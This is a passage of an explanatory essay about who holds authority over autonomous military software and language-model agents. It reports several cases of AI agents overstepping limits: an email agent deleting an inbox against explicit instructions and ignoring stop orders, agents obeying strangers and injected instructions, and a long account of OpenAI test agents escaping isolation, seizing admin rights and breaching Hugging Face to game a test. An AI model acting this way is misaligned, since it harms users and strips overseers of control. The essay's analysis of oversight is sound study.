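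A military could test the approval step sooner in a training exercise by adding known false targets to the reviewers' queue at a wartime pace and counting how many they reject.

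## Proposals to let software assign forces

Several proposals would have software assign aircraft, robots and soldiers to tasks, whereas targeting software proposes what to attack. A commander who accepts such a plan may know which units it uses but not why the software chose them. The proposals have little field evidence behind them and rest mostly on wargames, fictional missions and argument. The dispatcher program in the OFFSET exercises comes closest to a field trial.

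### Mosaic warfare

The best-known version comes from Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, a think-tank study that DARPA sponsored. DARPA's idea was to replace some large, self-contained units with many smaller ones that software could combine as needed. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed boats could take the place of three destroyers. An enemy would find such a force harder to read, but a commander's staff would also struggle to manage so many pieces. Clark and colleagues therefore pair human command with machine control, in a cycle of six steps:

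1. The commander chooses an overall approach, enters the tasks into a computer and estimates the enemy's size and effectiveness.
2. Software lists the units she can currently communicate with, and keeps the list short enough for her to manage.
3. She chooses which of those units the software may use.
4. Each unit submits a bid based on its position, condition and abilities. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app.
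5. The software simulates possible combinations and proposes one or more plans, with units, tactics and movements for every task.
6. She and her staff check the plans against her strategy and her superiors' orders before she issues any.

The commander therefore decides at the beginning and the end of the cycle, but she has little to compare the plans with. Suppose she has 20 units and four tasks, and each unit can take one task or stay in reserve. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible assignments, and she might see three of them. Clark and colleagues expect the software to assess every combination, but at a million per second this would take three years. The software would need shortcuts, and whoever designed them would help decide which plans reached her.

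A dangerous assignment can also look like a harmless one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives an example in which software proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force goes into action, leaving it exposed when it is most vulnerable. Each is a single reassignment, so a commander skimming a list could easily miss the difference.

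Clark and colleagues recognise that some plans will be unfamiliar, and count this as an advantage because an unorthodox plan may surprise the enemy. Unfamiliar plans are also harder to review, since the commander has to tell an inspired plan from a mistaken one while her units move, lose contact or come under fire. In three wargames, the players tended to accept the software's plans "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this to the game, which used highly simplified units and had no real simulation behind its proposals. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the games are not evidence that commanders would review real plans properly.

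The review may also be temporary. Clark and colleagues suggest using the software for advice at first, then letting it manage the execution of tasks once users are more confident. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a good record would then shift real authority to the software.

When communications fail, a commander controls only the units she can still reach. Units that already have tasks carry on, using software to predict what the others are doing. Clark and colleagues prefer this arrangement to mission command as militaries now practise it, in which a superior states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that a junior officer cut off from headquarters has no planning staff and may decide badly or fall back on predictable habits. A good planning tool could give such an officer more real authority than she has now. But *Mosaic Warfare* (2022), a report from the Norwegian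 Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), calls the concept speculative and notes that little has been written about it.

### Machines that direct soldiers

Some units in a mosaic force would have human crews, so the software's plan would tell people where to go. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) think that many future teams will work this way, with software choosing targets and setting goals while humans do the physical work. They call these teams minotaurs, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. The analyst Paul Scharre had used the centaur, which has a human head and a horse's body, as an image for teams in which people direct machines. Sparrow and Henschke's argument has four main premises.

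Sparrow and Henschke begin with the claim that software is better at planning than robots are at moving through mud, forests or buildings. In Amazon's warehouses, software chooses storage locations that save time and directs workers to the goods, which they could not find without it. But a warehouse is a poor guide to a battlefield, because its owner designed it around software that has a record of where everything is, whereas an enemy hides things. They also say that machines do not yet outperform generals, because simulations represent units and terrain poorly. Their claim is more convincing for depots and supply convoys than for close combat.

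Another premise is that battles will become too fast for people, so armies that let software direct the fighting will beat armies that do not. This is plausible for missile defence, as the Patriot engagements showed, but less so for moving a battalion, which takes hours however quickly someone decides to do it. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, asks whether a faster tempo is always necessary and quotes the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind".

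Sparrow and Henschke also predict that soldiers will trust reliable software too much, until they treat its advice as an order. The evidence for this automation bias is mixed, since the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment seldom followed wrong AI advice. But an army could produce the same obedience without this bias, because a soldier who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong will have to explain himself, while one who follows it can blame the software. Sparrow and Henschke add that if the software draws on many sensors, a soldier may be wrong to ignore it because doing so puts others at risk.

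The last premise is that if software prevents friendly fire and keeps soldiers alive, commanders may have a moral duty to let it direct them. But software can prevent friendly fire only if it has accurate information about where friendly forces are, and the Patriot batteries lacked that information in 2003.

Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the objection that a machine would treat soldiers merely as tools, and that its power over them would be arbitrary because it cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons. They reply that human officers also send soldiers to their deaths, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. This reply is incomplete because soldiers who agree to serve under officers have not necessarily agreed to serve under software. A 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow found US military cadets more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the robots than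 in teams where the machine gave directions.

They also concede that whether a team counts as a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws its boundary. A squad that takes directions from software looks like a minotaur, but if an officer commands the software, the larger team looks like a centaur. Whether she is really in command depends on how quickly she can change the software's directions to the squad.

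### Mission command for a robot

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that commanders direct capable robots as they direct subordinate officers under mission command. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the intended result, and the robot works out how to achieve it. The robot can also divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues think direct supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and gives an enemy a radio link to attack.

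A fictional casualty evacuation illustrates this. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences rule out a rescue by air, so the commander turns to a robotic ground vehicle. It offers her three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one slow and well hidden. She chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify her and make a recommendation.

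The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% to the travel time. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't reach her. It takes the detour anyway, and her approval arrives when it is partway around. If the planned trip takes 40 minutes, the 5% limit is 2 minutes and the detour adds 2 minutes 48 seconds. If the earlier slowdown is added, the total delay could reach 4 minutes.

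Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working well, since a good human driver would have done much the same. The decision seems right on the facts they give. But the commander had ordered the vehicle to notify her without saying whether it should wait for an answer. The vehicle's designers had decided that for her by letting it relax some of her limits when it lost contact. When she gave her approval, the vehicle was already doing what she approved.

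The outcome also depends on why she set the limit. If she had wanted the vehicle off that ground before her own artillery opened fire, a detour that served the stated aim could have killed the casualty. A commander can reduce this danger by giving reasons for her limits, but the machine then has to interpret them correctly.

### Authority built in before the operation

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University would settle more of these questions before the operation, by writing the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the acceptable risk into the software. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, they argue that asking a human to approve the final action comes too late, because software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the human few choices. This is a strong objection to the last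 step of the mosaic cycle.

One proposal describes the software's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how often something changes. An aim such as reaching a hospital changes slowly and so has a low frequency, while a reaction to a fallen tree has a high one. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, and applying it to A(f) gives what the machine actually does, S(f). In this scheme, stable aims persist while the software adjusts its faster reactions to the circumstances.

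Choosing the weights is the difficult part. Suppose the evacuation vehicle can take the detour, which adds 7% to the trip, or cross open ground, which adds no time but has an exposure score of 10. If each point of exposure counts as much as a 0.5% delay, open ground counts as a 5% delay, which is less than the detour's 7%, so the vehicle crosses open ground. At 1% per point, open ground counts as a 10% delay, so the vehicle takes the detour. Whoever chose the weight has therefore chosen the route, perhaps months earlier and without knowing anything about this casualty. The commander has real authority over the choice only if she sets the weights herself and understands their effects.

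A lost connection matters less under this arrangement because the vehicle carries its weights on board. For the same reason, a commander who learns something during an outage cannot change the weights.

An earlier version of the proposal gave people a larger part during the operation. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, set out a scale of five levels:

| Level | What the software does | Where human authority lies |
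|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathers data and makes recommendations | A person decides directly |
| 2 | Ranks options and shapes plans | A person decides, relying on the software |
| 3 | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | A person oversees and can intervene |
| 4 | Selects and carries out actions within set missions | People design and authorise the system beforehand |
| 5 | Directs itself in complex environments | People set policy and are absent when it acts |

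Annett and Giordano warn that the higher levels make it less clear who is responsible, because they spread authority across designers, commanders and operators. They would let commanders adjust the level to the mission and its risks, and require human consent at certain thresholds of escalation. The evacuation vehicle starts at about level 3, because the commander can still intervene. When it loses contact, it moves to something like level 4, although nobody has ordered the change. If the detour crossed a threshold that required consent, the vehicle would have to wait for consent that could not reach it, and Annett and Giordano do not say what it should do then. In their Breaking Defense piece, they argue against stopping to ask for human input, so the two versions of their proposal could lead the same vehicle to act differently.

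### Stopping when nobody answers

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, is clearer about what should happen when no human responds. He argues that if a machine acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. He proposes that a mechanism outside the AI model decide whether each action is authorised. For a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a limited time and then abort if nobody had authorised it. The system could act alone when little was at stake and the action was reversible. The operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort.

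This rule works well for a missile strike, because a commander can usually order a strike later but can never undo one. It fits the evacuation less well. If the system classifies the detour as routine movement, the vehicle goes ahead. If it classifies the detour as high-stakes because a life depends on it, the vehicle requests approval, waits and then aborts, leaving a wounded soldier beside a fallen tree. On the 40-minute trip, even a 3-minute wait would add more time than the detour. Doing nothing is safe only on missions where delay does little harm, so someone has to identify those missions in advance.

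Oktenli's rule also has trouble with force assignments. He gives repositioning as an example of an action an agent might take on its own, but moving the screening force away from the main force is also repositioning. He recognises that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and proposes tying autonomy to what an action affects. That would help only if the system detected that moving one unit endangered another.

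*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, bases what software may do on the level of command instead. Software could propose plans for an operational commander to approve, but at the tactical level it could give only alerts and suggestions. Annett and Giordano would allow more autonomy in time-sensitive operations, many of which are tactical. The Brazilian proposal would make some tactical decisions slower in order to keep people in charge where weapons are used.

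### Who could change the vehicle's orders

Under mosaic warfare, the commander would have approved the vehicle and its route as part of a larger plan. If the vehicle lost contact, it would carry on with its task. But commanders control the forces they can communicate with, so if the vehicle came within another commander's communications range, software might offer it to him for a different job unless somebody had reserved it for the casualty. In a minotaur team, the software could order soldiers travelling with the vehicle to clear the tree or carry the stretcher. An officer could overrule the software only if she could contact it or the soldiers.

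| Proposal | Who sets the instruction | Who can change it during the operation | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic warfare | The commander sets tasks, chooses available units and approves a plan | The commander, for units she can reach | Units continue their tasks and predict what others will do |
| Meaningful Human Command | The commander states her intent and limits | The commander while in contact; the robot may relax some limits | The robot serves the intent and reports when it can |
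| Synthesized Command and Control | Commanders and designers encode intent and weights beforehand | Software adjusts within its design; people recalibrate it | The encoded limits still apply |
| *Losing the Loop* | An operator at low levels; designers and authorisers at high ones | Commanders can adjust the level and intervene at checkpoints | Unspecified |
| Oktenli's permission check | People set in advance what needs authorisation | A person authorises each high-stakes action | High-stakes actions stop; low-stakes ones can continue |

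The proposals differ most in what the software should do when the commander is silent. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle would use its own judgement, while Oktenli's system would treat the silence as a refusal of any serious action. Neither rule suits every mission, so a commander should choose one for each task and state it in her orders, which would have taken one more sentence in the evacuation.

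### Intent and surprise

A commander can state her intent only in terms of what she expects. The fallen tree was a surprise, but an easy one to handle because it affected travel time, which she had mentioned in her order. Suppose instead that the vehicle had come across a second wounded soldier. Her order was to save one life, stay hidden and avoid delay. Stopping might save the second soldier or lead to the first one's death, and she did not specify how to weigh these possibilities.

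Defenders of mission command can reply that no order to a human subordinate covers everything either. Armies developed mission command because superiors could not foresee events and subordinates could not always consult them. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that a machine's orders cover every case. Human drivers would also disagree about the second casualty, and some would choose badly.

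But a lieutenant fills the gaps in an order with training, experience and a sense of what the commander would want. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. They rate the other principles, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, as applicable at least within limits. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" for most of these. Hepworth and colleagues justify the change partly with the evacuation story, in which they decided how well the vehicle would understand its orders. They also acknowledge that researchers have not measured or even defined a machine's understanding in this setting.

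Copies of the same software may also fail together. Suppose the same kind of surprise occurs in 20 evacuations, and the driver in each, human or software, has a 5% chance of making the wrong decision. On average, one evacuation goes wrong either way. If 20 human drivers decide independently, there is practically no chance that all of them will be wrong. If 20 copies of one program face the same situation, that chance could be as high as 5%.

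One advantage of software over a lieutenant is that a commander can run the same order through a simulator thousands of times before the operation and correct it when the result is not what she meant. However, this works only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that a military can list its units and data feeds but not every reassignment that software might create by combining them. In its example, a test that treated moving a maintenance unit and moving the main force's screen as the same kind of reassignment could try only the first and pass the software without revealing that it would leave the main force unscreened.

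## Instructions and approvals given to language-model agents

Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation vehicle is fictional, but many people already give orders in ordinary sentences to language-model agents. These are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as email or a web browser. In February 2026, one of them deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend. She had told the agent to ask first (Fortune, 2026).

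Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small desktop computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her posts about what happened. She asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began moving hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

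The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue said this had made her overconfident. The US Army had become similarly overconfident in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War.

### How the instruction dropped out

A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. For an agent, that text includes the user's messages, the agent's own replies and everything it has read, such as the emails. When the window is nearly full, the software condenses the older text into a summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from there. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards detail to save space. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction was lost in the process.

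To see why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox, suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each email takes up 500, and each compaction leaves a summary of 20,000 and has a 90% chance of preserving a given instruction.

| Emails the agent reads | Compactions | Chance that the instruction survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 59% |
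| 5,000 | 13 | 25% |

The figures are illustrative, and in practice a rule that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next. But a test on an inbox that fits in the context window never puts the instruction at risk, however many weeks it lasts. A restriction is also easier to lose than a task. Every email the agent opened was a reminder that it was sorting email, but Yue's condition was only half a sentence near the beginning. Without that condition, the agent still had a clear goal but no reason to wait.

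OpenClaw is not the only system that can lose part of a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, warns that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Yue was in the loop only because of a sentence in the conversation. If compaction removed that sentence, she was on the loop instead, though nobody had changed a mode and she had no switch to check.

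The agent's own answer complicates this explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered that it needed her approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If that was accurate, the agent still had the instruction and disregarded it. However, her question repeated the rule, so the model could have written the same reply even if the original instruction was gone. A language model's account of its past behaviour is newly written text and may not match what happened. Tom's Hardware takes a middle view, that compaction left the agent with an imprecise version of the order.

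The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. Text in this file survives compaction, which would help if the instruction had been lost, but not if the agent had read it and gone ahead anyway. Tom's Hardware lists other suggestions from readers, including a larger context window, a second agent to watch the first, and limits on how much damage the agent could do. A larger window only postpones compaction, and a second agent could lose the same rule. Limits are more dependable because if the software lets an agent label emails but not delete them, the agent can't delete them even if it has forgotten the instruction. Oktenli's permission check for military systems uses the same idea.

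### Why her messages did not stop the agent

The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots in which the agent proposed a "Nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue told it not to, but it continued.

According to Tom's Hardware, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, and readers later told her that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If they are right, the program acts on that word directly, while a longer message goes to the model, which has to interpret it along with everything else in its context window. Alternatively, the agent may have been partway through a batch of actions and did not process new messages until it had finished. The published accounts do not show whether either explanation is correct.

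A human assistant would have understood either of Yue's messages, but a convention she did not know about may have determined whether they worked as a command to the program or as one more remark to the model. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown had the opposite problem, because his order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Both people had the right to decide but were mistaken about what their words would do. Shutting down the processes worked because it did not depend on the model, but Yue had to be near the computer to do it.

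### Who outranks whom

An instruction that stays in the context window may still conflict with others, so developers rank them. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and sets it out in its Model Spec. It published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The table gives the levels in the 2025 version, from highest to lowest.

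| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | Root rules |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model | Root and system |
| User | The person using the application | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Default habits in the Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |
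| No authority | The model's own messages, tool output, quoted text | Ignored as an instruction unless a higher level lends it authority |

If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies. In a separate explanation of the system, OpenAI says that a hard safety rule overrides a request for help with making a bomb, while a request for a humorous insult overrides the default against abuse.

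A web page has no authority over an agent. If an agent opens a page that contains an order to forward the user's files, it should treat the order as information about the page. The user can make an exception by telling the agent to follow the steps on a particular page.

It is harder to establish how much authority a message from another agent has. The Spec ranks messages by role, a label that the application attaches and the model cannot change. Under its definitions, another agent's message has a user's authority if the application delivers it as a user message, but none if it arrives as the output of a tool. The user role is also a catch-all for data that developers want to give the model. A programmer may therefore decide how much authority one agent has over another while thinking only about how to pass data between them.

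If Yue's model followed a ranking like this one, her orders to stop should have taken priority, because they outranked anything in an email and came after her first request. But a model can rank only the instructions it still has. Compaction might also lower an instruction's rank without deleting it. If the software presents the summary as the model's own earlier message, the summary has no authority under a strict reading of the Spec, even where it repeats a user's rule.

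Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. That version also moves the duty to control side effects from root to user level, so users can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he relays an AI model's assessment that users could already do much the same. The change gives more say to users who understand the side effects, but it reduces protection for those who don't.

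All of this describes what OpenAI wants. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. The article links the update to scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### One instruction, several agents

An instruction can go wrong in more ways when one agent passes it to another. OpenAI offers developers a feature in which a root agent creates subagents, exchanges messages with them and combines their results into one answer. The subagents use the same model as the root agent and have access to the same tools.

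Suppose an office manager uses such a system to clear out ten old mailboxes. She tells the coordinating agent to list the emails the firm could delete, and to delete nothing until she approves. It gives each mailbox to a subordinate agent. Her condition can fail at several points:

1. The coordinating agent's conversation grows long, and compaction drops the condition before it has assigned the last few mailboxes.
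2. The coordinating agent writes its own version of the task. "List what we could delete" becomes "clear out old messages", which alters the instruction.
3. The condition reaches a subordinate as a user message, but a developer message tells every agent to finish its task without asking questions. The developer's instruction outranks the manager's.
4. An email in the mailbox contains instructions of its own. They have no authority, but the subordinate follows them anyway.
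5. The subordinate reports that the mailbox is done. The coordinating agent merges ten such reports, and the manager approves a list of deletions that have already happened.

If each assignment has a 95% chance of keeping the condition, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%. The manager talks only to the coordinating agent, so she might never see the assignment that went wrong. Any subordinate agent that has lost the condition still has the tool for deleting email.

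Text can also gain authority as agents pass it on. If the coordinating agent copies a suggestion from a web page, which has no authority, into a subordinate's task, the suggestion may arrive as a user message and carry a user's authority. The subordinate then cannot tell where the suggestion came from.

According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec has a note against using delegation to get around restrictions. The note covers a coordinating agent that knows it may not delete anything and asks a subordinate to do it instead. It does not help if the coordinating agent has lost the restriction or the subordinate never received it. The manager would be safer if the software copied her exact words to every subordinate, and safer still if it withheld the delete tool until she had approved the list.

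### Agents that obeyed strangers

A chain of command works only if the agent knows who is giving the order. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that had email accounts, files, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to make them fail. The paper's eleven case studies include agents that complied with people who were not their owners. The agents ran on OpenClaw and needed no human approval for individual actions (Bau Lab, 2026).

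*ClawSafety* (2026), a later study of the same kind of agent, summarises the finding as the lack of a reliable "stakeholder model" for telling an owner's instructions from anyone else's. OpenAI's ranking would not supply one, because it separates users from developers but not one user from another. If an application delivered everyone's messages in a group chat as user messages, a stranger could cancel the owner's order without breaking the ranking, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level.

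Software could check which account sent each message and show the model whether that account belongs to the owner. A name alone would not be enough, because the researchers also documented people pretending to be someone else.

*ClawSafety* draws a stronger conclusion from the study, that prompt injection is a structural weakness and not a fixable bug. Prompt injection means putting instructions into material that an agent will read. The weakness is real, but the website also records successes, including those of one agent, Ash, which failed in several cases but consistently refused injected instructions in more than 14 variants. Case studies like these are good evidence that an agent can obey the wrong person, but they cannot establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

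### How often agents exceed their authority

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a paper by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs. If that rate applied to everyday work and each task were independent, the chance of an agent overstepping at least once in ten delegated tasks would be 88%.

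The everyday rate could be much lower if the researchers chose tasks that tempted agents to overstep. The figure may also hide differences in seriousness, because opening one file too many and emptying an inbox could each count once. The percentage also does not distinguish agents that lost an instruction from agents that still had it and acted against it, although those faults need different remedies. SmarterArticles is a blog describing someone else's research, so its figure is better treated as a sign that overstepping is common in tests than as a forecast.

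OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, including its ranking of instructions. OpenAI also writes the rules and trains the models, so its tests can show whether it is meeting its own aims, but an outside check would carry more weight. Any such test would also have to include tasks long enough to cause compaction and instructions that pass through several agents, because a model could rank every instruction correctly in short conversations and still fail as Yue's agent did.

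### Approval given in advance

An agent that asked before every action would save its user little work, so people give standing approvals. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the new Model Spec. In one, before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours. Once the user agrees, it must stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

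A third user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. The user never mentioned bank details, but anyone who gives such an approval assumes that the money will go to the supplier.

It is sensible for a model to read an approval by its purpose, as a good bookkeeper would, but the model then decides which cases the approval was never meant to cover. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and the bill payments illustrate his point. Suppose a supplier that usually charges $900 sends a bill for $4,900. The bill is under the limit, but the user might well want to see it. If the supplier sends ten such bills in a month, the model could pay $49,000 without any single bill exceeding the limit. A user who thinks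 of this beforehand can prevent it by adding a monthly limit.

Whoever sets a spending limit for an agent approves in advance every purchase below it, including purchases nobody imagined at the time. The fixed limit on civilian deaths in the officers' account of targeting in Gaza worked the same way.

### Watching instead of approving

Some agents let users turn off approval requests altogether. Doing so can be interpreted as surrendering oversight, which Aghion and Tirole's model would predict once the agent has a good record. Yue's confidence after weeks with the test inbox fits this interpretation.

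Another interpretation is that she now supervises by watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Approving everything can be a poor use of attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and its user has 20 minutes to check them. If she has to approve them all, she has 6 seconds for each. If she gives standing approval to the 180 that only read or search, she has a minute for each of the 20 that send, pay or delete. As long as the software sorts the actions correctly, giving up her formal say over the 180 gives her real authority over the other 20.

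Watching an agent without approving its actions is riskier, because the agent acts while the user is still working out what is wrong. If it handles one email a second and she needs 40 seconds to notice a fault and stop it, it will have handled 40 emails. She can probably restore emails it moved to a trash folder, but she cannot recall those it sent to customers. It therefore makes sense to approve irreversible actions beforehand and only watch reversible ones.

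Records of how people use agents could help to choose between the two interpretations. If experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted more often, they would probably still be paying attention. But they might also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, or because unsupervised agents make more mistakes. A low number of interruptions is also ambiguous, since the agent may be working well or the user may not be paying attention. Even an accurate count would not show whether users were watching the screen. The companies that sell agents hold most of these records and have an interest in finding that their customers supervise agents well.

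Yue was still supervising the agent. She saw its plan, objected and ordered it to stop, but neither message had any effect. A user who plans to rely on interrupting an agent should therefore find out which command stops it, and from which device, before giving it access to an important inbox.

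## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told the agents to do this. Unlike Summer Yue, who saw her agent deleting email and ordered it to stop, OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack while it was happening, so they gave no order to stop. They traced the attack to their agents on 20 July.

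Two reports came out on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. For the other, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers also had a copy of the message board on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

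### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to exploit that vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions said that agents could use only that vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without some of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use.

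OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task could obey its instructions and fail, or look for another way to pass. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board.

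### From a note in May to an attack in July

The agents were in separate environments but shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

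On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and the improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down.

Staff then found an intruder in the service, took the service offline and replaced it, which erased the messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and that day they set up new message boards.

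On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. Early the next morning, agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They also copied private code and data.

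At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. The biggest interruption to the attack may therefore have been an accident. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face did this without knowing where the agents came from.

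Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

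On 19 July, agents set off an alert inside OpenAI's systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely attackers.

### Which agents directed the others

Some agents directed others, but no single agent commanded the attack. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board by asking for help with its task. About ten hours later, it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Other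 agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, then took the lead in the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work into "lanes".

These coordinators had no formal authority, because OpenAI had not appointed them and other agents could refuse their assignments. Their real authority came from knowing more than the newcomers and having work ready to hand out. But of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour, only 25 had direct assignments or a division of labour among their reasons for joining. Most seem to have joined mainly because they hoped to learn how the test was scored.

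Coordinators could also persuade other agents. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. When one agent tried to postpone such an experiment, another told it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it then agreed.

The agents developed rules for shared work, with owners, holds and vetoes. In one team, only one agent could write to a shared store. When it stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later returned and accepted the change. The rules worked less well when another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when it got no reply. The Electric Elves agents had made the same mistake when they treated five minutes of silence as permission to cancel a meeting.

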